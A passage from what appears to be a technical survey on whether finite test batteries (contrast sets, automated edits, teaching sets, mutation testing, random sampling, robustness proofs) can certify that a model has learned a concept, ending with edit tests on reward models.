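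RoBERTa's scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the edit counts reflect how people write edits, which has changed less since 2021. The experts who write contrast sets may be more inventive than crowd workers. Anyone planning to use a battery can check this with little effort by first sorting its edits into types.

### Edits written by people and edits found by a program

A program can instead look for edits that change a particular model's answer. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, first find the words that most influence the model's prediction. Their program blanks out some of these words, and a language model fills the gaps with text that suits a different label. The program tries larger and smaller gaps, keeps the most promising versions and stops when the prediction changes.

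Ross and colleagues compared the program's edits with human edits on 76 film reviews from the IMDb contrast set, all ones where the human edit had changed the prediction of their own model, a large version of RoBERTa. The edits were similar in size, at 0.149 of the review's length for people and 0.179 for the program. But they generally altered different parts of the text, and on average the program changed only 29.8 percent of the original words that people had changed.

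The difference is partly due to their aims. Ross and colleagues point out in a footnote that the human editors wanted to change the correct label, while the program only has to change the model's answer. Someone still has to label each of the program's edits, but any edit that leaves the correct label unchanged has exposed an error.

One edit changed the score in an enthusiastic review from 7/10 to 4/10, and the model then classified the review as negative even though the text remained overwhelmingly positive. Ross and colleagues examined 902 of the smallest edits and found that numerical scores were among the items the program added or removed most disproportionately. The model had apparently learned to rely on the score when there was one. Human edits could easily miss this rival rule, because an editor who turns a favourable review into a hostile one will probably lower the score as well,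 and a rule based only on the score then gives the right answer.

Because the search looks for edits that the model responds to, it can also miss the many errors in which the model fails to respond. If the Canberra scorer judged answers by length, the program would find that shortening an answer changes the verdict. It would not select the edit that replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney", which should change the verdict but doesn't. Edits that people write to change the correct label are better suited to finding such errors.

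Language models that write edits without retrieved text can fall back on the same easy changes as people. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to contradict the hypothesis "My taxes are $135", and it wrote "My taxes are not $135". When they gave it words from a sentence their system had retrieved from a large text collection, about someone who spent over $2,000 on a computer, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". They report that retrieved text also helps people write more varied edits.

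They trained models on the same 1,700 or so film reviews, adding either human edits or these machine edits. Human edits gave higher accuracy on the human-written contrast set (86.7 percent versus 84.6). Machine edits gave higher accuracy on sentences from another collection of reviews (90.8 versus 88.2) and on tweets (78.1 versus 75.8). The gaps are small, but they fit Joshi and He's finding that a model does best on edits like those it trained on. A model may therefore score well on human edits because it has learned how people edit.

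### Searching for rivals written as code

The methods described so far choose edits without first specifying a rule the model might be following. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead has a language model propose surface patterns that a classifier might use, then checks each one. Its main test used BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI.

GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without seeing the labels, and proposed up to five patterns per batch. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. One line, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "no", "not" or "never". Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote any lines that did not match. The system also merged nearly identical patterns.

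The system then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label in 70 percent of the examples. The odds of that label had to be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern was present, and the result had to pass a significance test that limits the expected share of false discoveries. The association also had to appear in the remaining 30 percent. The system then removed further duplicates and kept the ten patterns that scored highest on strength, frequency and precision.

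The last stage used edits to test whether each model relied on these patterns. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code confirmed that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new version without being given the intended label, and the system discarded the edit if Qwen's label differed from the intended one. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as exploited if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

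| Stage | Patterns remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed by GPT-4o | 625 |
| After removing duplicate descriptions | 395 |
| With working code | 301 |
| After merging patterns that cover the same examples | 172 |
| Highest-scoring patterns that passed the statistical filter | 10 |
| Confirmed by edits in BERT | 9 |
| Confirmed by edits in RoBERTa | 6 |

The confirmed patterns included high word overlap between the two sentences, which the models associated with entailment, and negation in the hypothesis, which they associated with contradiction. RoBERTa showed almost no response to three contradiction patterns that BERT used, so the two models had learned different rules from the same data.

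The confirmations are less certain than the totals suggest. A reviewer examined 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and judged that five had not fully kept their label, though all five were borderline, such as changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten did change the label, even a model that followed the intended concept perfectly would lose up to 10 points of probability on average. The drops for word overlap were 11 to 15 points, but several of the others were only 7 to 9.

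A failure to confirm a pattern is also only weak evidence that the model does not use it. The pattern with the strongest association in the data was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed the edit test on both models. But the test had only 27 pairs of examples, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimated that it had a 34 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that the test confirmed in BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava think the model probably does not use the pattern, but ruling it out would require more pairs.

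### How much the search overlooks

Finding known shortcuts in MNLI is only weak evidence of how well the search would do on a new task, because GPT-4o's training data probably included some of the many papers on word overlap and negation. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the proposal stage with gpt-oss-120b, it recovered nine of GPT-4o's ten patterns. This could mean that there are few other patterns to find, or that the two models tend to miss the same ones.

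A more informative check used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. The comments are also annotated for eight identity groups, and classifiers often treat the mere mention of such a group as a sign of toxicity. Without seeing these annotations, the search found patterns covering six of the groups, missing "male" and "female". It also found three patterns outside the annotations, including frequent use of "you". Such results can help a tester estimate how much probability to leave for rivals nobody has listed (the catch-all), although a search may do better on well-known rivals than on those researchers have yet to notice.

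On film reviews, none of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava could test met their criteria at the edit stage. They tested five on SST-2, a set of short review sentences, and eight on IMDb. The data contained strong associations between labels and words like "excellent" or "stupid", but removing these words while keeping the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the right outcome, because such words express the opinion that the model has to identify.

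The model may still have had shortcuts. All ten patterns selected for IMDb concerned words of praise or criticism, so the edits never tested the numerical scores on which Ross and colleagues' model had relied. Their model was larger and of a different kind, so BERT may not rely on such scores. But a rival can go untested if the language model does not propose it or if it ranks below the top ten.

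Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two stages to RewardBench 2, a set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers that developers use to evaluate reward models. They did not test any reward model, so the results describe only the data. In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words had 6.4 times the odds of being rejected. In the factuality subset, section headings were associated with preferred answers.

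In the safety subset, a request for personal information followed by a refusal phrase was associated with preferred answers (odds ratio 161). Calling this pattern spurious is questionable, because refusing may be what makes many of those answers correct.

In another subset, Precise_IF, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say they cannot tell whether the subset has no surface signal or has one that their code cannot express. Topic and style, for example, are hard to capture in a line of Python that checks for words, counts and lengths. The subset may also have been too small for a weak association to show. A tester who reads "0 of 95" as evidence that no surface rival fits the data assumes that the list of candidates was good enough.

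### Using disagreement to find unlisted rivals

One can also look for rivals without describing them first, by training several models on the same data and finding inputs where their answers differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a reason to expect such differences. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

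To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in some arbitrary choice, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. They then gave these models stress tests, which include edited inputs and data from new settings. The models did equally well on held-out data but differed on the stress tests. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

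Ravuru and Srivastava trained three BERT models with the same method for reducing shortcuts, changing only the seed. All three scored about 84 percent on ordinary MNLI items, but they scored 37, 51 and 75 percent on HANS items where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words without following from it. If one of these models passed a battery of tests, that would be little evidence about the other two, so a developer who retrains a model has to test it again.

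Changing the random seed exposes a rival only if some of the runs avoid it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish failures that vary between runs from failures where a shortcut improves predictions on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider suspicious, and a model can improve its predictions by using the marks. Models that differ only in their seed would all tend to learn this shortcut, so comparing them would not expose it.

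Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train models to disagree. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Suppose every cow in the labelled training images stands on grass and every camel on sand. One head can learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and both will fit the training data perfectly. The method also needs a pool of unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the model. The network learns by minimising

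total loss = Σ error(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ imbalance(i)

The error term makes each head i fit the labelled data. I(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled pool, which is zero if one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The last term penalises heads that give nearly everything in the pool the same label. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same feature.

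After training, a person labels the inputs on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most right. For example, a photo of a cow in the desert would help show whether a head relies on the animal or the background. In experiments where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four new labels did better than two methods that retrained a model on 128. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a related procedure that trains one model normally, then trains another to fit the same data but predict differently from the first on inputs from outside that data.

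Both methods are meant to produce a better model, but a tester can use the disputed inputs to test an existing model. The tester does not have to name "background" as a possible rival beforehand. The heads do not come with descriptions, so a person may have to study the disputed inputs to work out what each head responds to. The model under test may also follow none of the rules the heads learned.

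The unlabelled pool limits what this procedure can find. Lee and colleagues treat two rules as equivalent if they give the same answers on everything in the pool. If the pool for the Canberra scorer contains no numbered lists, no pair of heads can disagree about lists. The number of heads is another limit, and Lee and colleagues mostly used two. They also say that the heads will not diverge if only one rule fits the training data. But heads might also fail to diverge because the other rules were too hard for the network to learn, so a tester can't conclude from their agreement that no other rule fits.

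The procedure also favours rivals that are very different. Suppose all 16 kinds of answer in the Canberra example are equally common in the pool. "Accept if true" and "accept if long" then agree on exactly half of them and have zero mutual information. But "accept if true" and "accept if the claim is true, or if the answer is both long and confident" agree on 14 of the 16 and have about 0.55 bits of mutual information, compared with 1 bit for two copies of "accept if true". The training penalises this second pair of heads, so it is more likely to produce the length rule, which a simple edit would have exposed anyway.

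The rule about long and confident answers is more dangerous because it passed all eleven items around the short, plain pivot. If one head learned that rule and the other learned f\*, labelling one disputed answer would decide between them, whereas labelling answers at random would take eight on average. To find such a rival, the developer would have to reward disagreement on a small part of the pool instead of across all of it, and the pool would have to include some false answers that are both long and confident.

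## Conditions under which a finite battery can certify a concept

To certify a concept without testing every input, the tester needs an assumption that links the tested items to the untested ones, because searching for rivals cannot show that none remain. Learning theory, software engineering, statistics and formal verification each offer such an assumption. These assumptions support different conclusions, and only some of those conclusions are about the concept.

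### When the possible rivals are few

If the tester knows that the model's rule belongs to a limited class, a model that passes every item in a specifying set for f\* must follow f\*. A specifying set, also called a teaching set, is a set of items on which f\* is the only rule in the class that gets every answer right. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of items needed to specify its hardest rule. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) credits this definition to Goldman and Kearns.

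Parity rules show how much a restriction can help. A parity rule accepts an answer if an odd number of the yes/no features in a chosen subset are present. Four features have 16 subsets, so there are 16 parity rules. "Accept if true" is the parity rule whose subset contains only truth.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, count the survivors for a wider family of linear rules:

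rules remaining = Q^(d − r)

Here d is the number of features, Q is the number of values each can take, and r is the number of independent examples, those whose answers do not follow from the others. For the parity rules, Q is 2 and d is 4, so each independent example halves the number of remaining rules, and four independent examples leave one rule.

The original Canberra answer and its three label-keeping edits are independent in this sense. If the scorer follows a parity rule and accepts both the original and the shortened version, length cannot be in its subset, because shortening the answer would then have reversed the verdict. Accepting the other two edits rules out tone and source in the same way. The subset cannot be empty, since the scorer would then reject everything, so it must contain only truth. If the scorer could follow any rule, the same four passes would leave 4,096 possible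 rules, and identifying the right one would require testing all 16 kinds of answer.

Even in this small case, the items needed depend on the class of rules being considered. "Accept everything" passes the same four items, but it is not a parity rule. It belongs to a class of 32 rules made up of the parity rules and their opposites. Within that class the tester also needs the "Sydney" version, so all five Canberra items are needed, and together they are enough.

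Items picked at random do nearly as well. Alpay and Alakkad's formula gives a 31 percent chance that four random items identify a parity rule on four features, and a 94 percent chance that eight do. They also prove that finding the smallest battery of examples that settles a given question is NP-complete, so no known method always does it quickly for large classes.

A smaller class of rules does not always allow a shorter battery. For example, a natural way for a scorer to work is to give each feature a weight, add up the weights of the features present, and accept if the total reaches a cutoff. Only 1,882 of the 65,536 rules on four features have this form, yet the tester still needs all 16 items to identify "accept if true".

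Suppose a rule gives truth a weight of 3 and each of three surface features a weight of 1. With a cutoff of 4, the rule errs only on true answers that are short, plain and uncited. With a cutoff of 3, it errs only on false answers that are long, confident and sourced. For each remaining kind of answer, other weights produce a rule that errs only on that kind, so the battery must test all 16. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) notes that, in general, the hardest weighted rule on n features needs all 2^n inputs. But any two parity rules disagree on half of all inputs, so a few items separate them. The number of tests needed therefore depends on both how many rival rules there are and how closely the nearest ones resemble f\*.

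The assumption fails if the model's rule lies outside the class, and a minimal battery cannot reveal this. Exactly one parity rule fits any verdicts the scorer gives on four independent items. Extra items can reveal the failure. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) extends specifying sets to a rule h outside the class. At most one rule in the class agrees with h on such a set, and adding an item on which that rule and h differ separates h from the whole class. But that item is difficult to find without knowing h.

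### Why exams work on people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, use a similar idea to explain why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way. Countless misunderstandings of haikus are possible, but the ones people have are few and structured, and a good exam has a question to expose each of them.

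In the formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function that marks every relevant string as valid or invalid. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

A keystone set is therefore a minimal specifying set for f\* within the class of human interpretations. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone set correctly but its interpretation is not f\*.

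Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystone sets are valid tests for language models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals F_h, the corresponding set for humans. This condition is stronger than necessary. It is enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h, because a keystone set that detects every human misunderstanding also detects those that models share. Models could even have misunderstandings that humans don't, as long as each one produces a wrong answer to some keystone question.

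To find out whether models meet the condition, the researchers tested seven of them on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and the models gave one in 211 of 224 cases (94.2 percent). The models then had to use the same concepts to classify examples, generate new ones under set constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

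In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

| Task | Responses collected | Reported failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 2,030 | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 224 | 0.40 | 40% |
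| Edit | 791 | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates count only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the study doubled those error rates to make 1 represent chance performance. It did not double the other two rates.

Failure rates differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. When generating examples, Gemini 2.0 failed on every game-theory concept it had defined correctly, but its failure rate on psychological biases was 0.18. Claude 3.5 never failed when generating or editing examples of biases. The average for editing mostly reflects game theory, which accounted for 630 of the 791 responses.

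Some generation failures may also be weak evidence about the concept, because the generation tasks tested more than the concept. Each literary example had to satisfy three extra constraints, such as avoiding adjectives or including the word "gravity", so a model could apparently write a good paradox and still fail. One possible constraint for symmetric games required every payoff in the table to be different across both players, which is impossible because both players receive the same payoff when they choose the same strategy. This constraint affects at most seven responses.

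### Larger keystone sets and the objections to them

Asking for a definition is only one question, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a real keystone set may need more. In a simulation, they required a correct definition and a number of correct classifications, then checked whether the model would answer ten further questions correctly. Adding questions to the keystone set produced only modest gains.

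Requiring all ten answers to be right is strict, since a model with an independent 95 percent chance of getting each question right would pass only about 60 percent of the time. But a specifying set should leave no errors, so the result still counts against the idea that a few more questions of the same kind would certify these models.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* disputes the claim about people, arguing that students memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding the material, and that others can give examples of a concept they cannot define. The post also objects that the study offers no way to prove that a set is a keystone set and did not give the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues rely instead on errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make.

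If people can also recite a definition without having the concept, the experiment shows that asking for a definition is a poor test of both people and models, not that models misunderstand in ways people never do. That weakens the paper's main claim but not the case against certification, because the models passed the test and then failed to use the concept.

The post also says the study inflated its figures by doubling them, and gives a corrected table. The correction is right for classification, but the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the study had not doubled. The post still treats the results, even with its lower figures, as some evidence that language models generalise poorly.

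In another of the study's experiments, each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified what it had written. On a scale where 1 is chance, inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. Inconsistency is a problem for any attempt to certify that f equals f\*, because certification requires a single f. A model that writes a poem as a haiku and then denies that it is one does not have a single interpretation of the concept, and a battery that only asks it to classify poems would miss this.

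### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. In related tests from 2026, some models still pass one kind of question and fail another. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can recognise what a person in a story knows or believes, and whether they can use this to predict or judge the person's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model scored 99.4 percent on recognition and 27.5 percent on application. On a second benchmark the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one of the applied tasks than at recognition. Interventions closed part of the gap, so some failures occurred because the model did not use knowledge it had.

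In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) extended the collection of grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues used. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for each of the collection's 16 concepts, and reviewed 1,600 of them by hand. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test inputs, up from three test inputs in the original, because more inputs make it easier to tell a model that has found the rule from one that relies on something incidental. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the test inputs right. Each model got all ten inputs right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

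If Qwen's errors had been spread evenly and independently over the inputs, it would have got all ten inputs right about 1 percent of the time. Its successes were probably more concentrated than that, but on the puzzles it did not fully solve, it must still have got at least 52 percent of the inputs right on average. It would have passed a single-input test on about half of those puzzles.

However, a wrong grid does not prove that the model had the wrong rule. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the puzzles as pictures and let it run code, it stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent. Some failures on a battery are therefore errors in applying a rule the model had correctly identified.

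None of these studies lists the ways in which models misunderstand concepts. Teachers can write good exams because they have seen many students make the same mistakes. Until researchers have a similar record for models, anyone who gives a model a human exam is assuming that the model could only have learned rules that a human might learn. The results for definitions suggest that this assumption is often wrong.

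### When simple faults stand in for complex ones

Programmers also have to test for faults they cannot list. Mutation testing checks whether their tests are sensitive enough. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as "<" in place of "≤" or "and" in place of "or", and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants, and a test kills a mutant if the mutant fails it. If a mutant passes every test, the programmer needs another test for that change, unless the change does not affect the program's behaviour.

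Real faults can be more complicated than a single changed symbol. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave two reasons why mutants might still represent them. The first is that competent programmers write programs that are close to correct. The second, called the coupling hypothesis, is that tests that catch all the simple faults are so sensitive that they also catch the complex ones.

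If it held for models, a tester would only need to rule out simple rivals. The evidence from software supports a weaker version. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs and found that 73 percent were coupled to mutants of the usual kinds. Mutation testing is therefore a useful guide to the quality of a test suite, but over a quarter of the faults were not coupled to any such mutant.

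The Canberra battery shows how the hypothesis can fail. If the program is "accept if true", a tool could replace truth with one of the three surface features, reverse the rule, make it accept everything or reject everything, or add a single condition such as "and long" or "or long". These changes produce 3 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 12 mutants, and the five Canberra items kill all of them.

The rule "accept if the claim is true and the answer is either long or confident" nevertheless passes all five tests. It combines two simple changes, first adding "and long" and then widening "long" to "long or confident". With only the first change, the rule would wrongly reject the shortened answer. But that answer is still confident, so the combined rule accepts it and errs only on true answers that are neither long nor confident.

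Faults that hide each other may be more common in trained models than in programs. A programmer has no particular reason to make two errors that cancel out on the tests. But in the scorer's training data, length, confidence and sources nearly always occur together, so a rule that lets one substitute for another fits the data well. Such a rule also tends to pass tests that remove one feature at a time.

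Mutation testing is a good way to find gaps in a battery, and it can be done without the model. A tool that tried pairs of changes would generate the rule about long or confident answers. That rule would survive the battery, showing the tester that a true, short, plain answer should be added. The tester could also train copies of the scorer to follow known shortcuts and check whether the battery fails them. This would give some evidence about how much of the catch-all would pass, but only for rivals that resemble the planted ones.

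### When the edits are a random sample

Random sampling requires no assumption about which rivals are possible. The tester states a distribution of edited inputs, draws items from it independently, and counts the failures. If the model fails on a share ε of the distribution, the chance that it passes n items in a row is

P(no failures) = (1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.01 and n = 299, the probability of passing every item, (1 − ε)^n, is 0.0495. A model that fails on 1 percent or more of the distribution would pass all 299 items less than 5 percent of the time. In statistical terms, 299 passes with no failures put the failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

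| Failure rate to exclude | Passes needed for 95% confidence | Passes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These figures assume no failures. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the 1 percent bound needs 473 items for 95 percent confidence.

The bound applies even to rivals that nobody has thought of, since it depends only on how often the model errs. The confident and the cautious tester, who drew different conclusions from the same pass in the Bayesian calculation, would report the same bound. The 95 percent is how often the procedure would catch a model that fails at least 1 percent of the time, not the probability that the model is good.

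The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose the scorer accepts any answer that is true, or that is both long and confident, and that answers that are false, long and confident make up 0.5 percent of the distribution. The scorer will judge all 299 random items correctly about 22 percent of the time, and its failure rate on that distribution is indeed below 1 percent. But on a different set of answers, a fifth of which are false, long and confident, it will be wrong a fifth of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about exams. A model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 percent on another such sample, but this expectation does not carry over to other uses of the concept.

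Most existing batteries do not meet the conditions for the bound. Experts who write contrast sets choose edits they find interesting rather than sampling them from a stated distribution. A tester can define a distribution by filling templates at random or giving a language model a fixed prompt, but the bound then covers only the edits that this process produces.

Edits of the same pivot are not independent. If a tester makes ten edits of each of 30 pivots, and a model that fails one edit of a pivot always fails the others, the 300 items provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. Passing them all then supports, at 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below about 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The tester can avoid this by drawing a new pivot for each edit, or by counting each contrast set as one item.

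Repeated testing can also make the bound misleading. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a scorer, each with a failure rate of 1 percent, and tests each on a separate sample of 299 items. The chance that at least one version passes is about 64 percent. If the developer reports only that version, the reported confidence is too high. The bound also fails to hold if the developer corrects the scorer's failures and then tests it on the same items. It is valid only if the scorer behaves in use as it did under test.

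Label errors matter more as the bound tightens. If 2 percent of the labels are wrong, a scorer that follows f\* perfectly will fail about six of 299 items.

Random sampling could in principle certify the concept itself, but it would need so many items that it has no advantage over testing each kind of answer once. In the Canberra example, if all 16 kinds are equally common, every rival concept errs on at least one sixteenth of the distribution. Passing 47 random items would rule out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence, whereas testing each kind once takes 16 items and gives certainty. With 20 features, there are roughly one million kinds, and random sampling would need about 3.1 million items for the same 95 percent confidence.

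### When a proof covers every edit in a set

A proof can cover far more edits than anyone could test. If each of the 20 words in a sentence has four permitted substitutes, the sentence has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. Researchers in certified robustness look for proofs that a model gives the same answer to every version in such a set.

For example, a simple sentiment model might add up a weight for each word, subtract 0.5, and call a review positive if the result is above zero. In "wonderful and moving", the permitted versions of "wonderful" have weights of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6, those of "moving" have weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3, and "and" has a weight of zero. The lowest possible result is 1.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.4, so the tester can establish that all nine versions are positive by checking this one sum.

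A similar method works for a neural network, even though it does more than add up weights. The method calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the first layer could take under the permitted substitutions, uses these to bound the numbers in the next layer, and continues to the output. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case, the proof is complete. The bounds become looser at each layer because they allow combinations of values that no actual sentence produces, so a failed proof does not show that the model makes a mistake.

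Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained models to keep these bounds tight. Their sentiment model correctly classified 75 percent of IMDb reviews when an attacker chose the substitutions, compared with 8 percent for a model trained normally and 35 percent for one trained on extra reviews with substituted words.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes a method that does not need access to a model's internals. For each decision, it runs the model on many randomly substituted versions of a text and takes the most common answer. If the lead is large enough, no permitted substitution can change the winner. This guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model's answer on a single text, and it is statistical because the method estimates the vote from a sample. Both papers used classifiers far smaller than the largest current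 language models, and the first approach is harder to apply to deeper networks because its bounds loosen through successive layers.

Even a perfect proof of this kind certifies only that the answer stays the same, and a scorer that accepts everything also meets that condition. The proof does not cover the "Sydney" edit, which would expose such a scorer.

The tester also has to be right about which substitutions keep the label. Lists of substitutes often come from measures of how similarly people use two words, and people use "Canberra" and "Sydney" in many of the same contexts. If a list allowed swapping them, the proof would guarantee that the scorer gives the true answer and the false one the same verdict.

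A proof could cover edits that change the label if someone could write down the correct answer for every input in the set. This is feasible for sums or for the operators in a logic problem, but not for the truth of every claim a person might make.

### From reliable behaviour to the concept

A short battery can certify the concept itself only under assumptions about which rules the model might follow. A specifying set certifies that the model follows f\* if the model's rule belongs to the class. Killing every simple mutant would also certify this if the coupling hypothesis had no exceptions. Nobody has yet established either condition for a language model trained on text.

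Random samples and proofs certify a model's behaviour within a range. A random sample puts a bound on how often the model errs across a distribution, and a proof rules out certain errors for every edit in a set. To conclude from either that the model has learned the concept, the tester must again assume something about the possible rivals, namely that none the model could have learned would behave equally well within that range. A developer who will use the scorer only on the kinds of answer sampled may not need that conclusion.

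## Edit tests on reward models trained from human preferences

Developers train another model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. During that training, the second model's answers drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the reward model usually ends up scoring kinds of answer that developers didn't test it on.

### How a reward model learns its scores

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer people preferred. In the usual set-up, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, they start from an existing language model and add a small final layer that turns each prompt and answer into a single score r. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

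P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the predicted probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer is 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people mostly chose answers that were both true and long, the choices alone do not show how much the score should depend on truth and how much on length.

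Developers then train a language model, called the policy, to earn high scores without straying too far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the ideal result of this training:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score/β)

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the model it started from. If β is 0.5 and the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, that answer's probability relative to the other answers becomes about 55 times what it would have been with a correct score.

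A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's answers are false, long and confident, and that the reward model wrongly scores these above all others. Best-of-64 then returns such an answer for about 47 percent of prompts (1 − 0.99^64). So a fault that affects 1 percent of the answers in a random test can affect nearly half of the answers users see.

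### An edit test with scores

A reward model outputs a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the tester measures how far each edit moves the score. The scores in this table are invented. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Version of the answer | Score | Change | Implied chance of beating the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain and true ("Canberra") | 2.0 | – | – |
| Padded with a sentence that repeats the answer | 2.9 | +0.9 | 71% |
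| Opened with "What a great question!" | 2.3 | +0.3 | 57% |
| Set out as a bulleted list | 2.5 | +0.5 | 62% |
| "Sydney" in place of "Canberra" | 0.8 | −1.2 | 23% |
| "Sydney" with all three additions | 2.5 | +0.5 | 62% |

Adding padding, flattery or bullets to an answer should not change its score, and replacing "Canberra" with the wrong city, "Sydney", should lower it. The false claim lowers this model's score by 1.2 points, which is more than any single surface edit adds. But the three surface edits together add 1.7 points, so a false answer with all three scores 0.5 points higher than the plain true one. A tester who only compared "Canberra" with "Sydney" in matching styles would see the right ranking every time. A policy trained on these scores would soon exploit the difference if it could learn padding and flattery more easily than factual accuracy.

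The padding in this example must add no information, because an edit that adds a useful fact ought to raise the score. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real information.

### Rewrites that change more than intended

Testers often ask a language model to make the edits, and it may change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews so that they didn't, and the rest so that they did.

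One garbled review beginning "It wsa great" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant ("Great to see") but also corrected the typos, and this version scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct effect of zero, while comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

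RATE makes this comparison for every answer in a dataset. Let R be the reward model's score. The estimated effect of an attribute for one answer is

- R(rewritten twice, attribute restored) − R(rewritten once, attribute removed), if the original had the attribute
- R(rewritten once, attribute added) − R(rewritten twice, attribute removed again), if it did not

RATE averages these differences. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is unbiased if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else.

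The requirement that effects add up excludes some of the rivals a tester should worry about most. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to answers that are both long and confident, and the rewriter always makes the tone confident. Given a set of hesitant answers, RATE would estimate that length adds a full point, although lengthening those answers without changing their tone would have added nothing. Effects can also cancel out in an average, so a model that rewards length in half of the answers and penalises it equally in the other half would appear unaffected by length.

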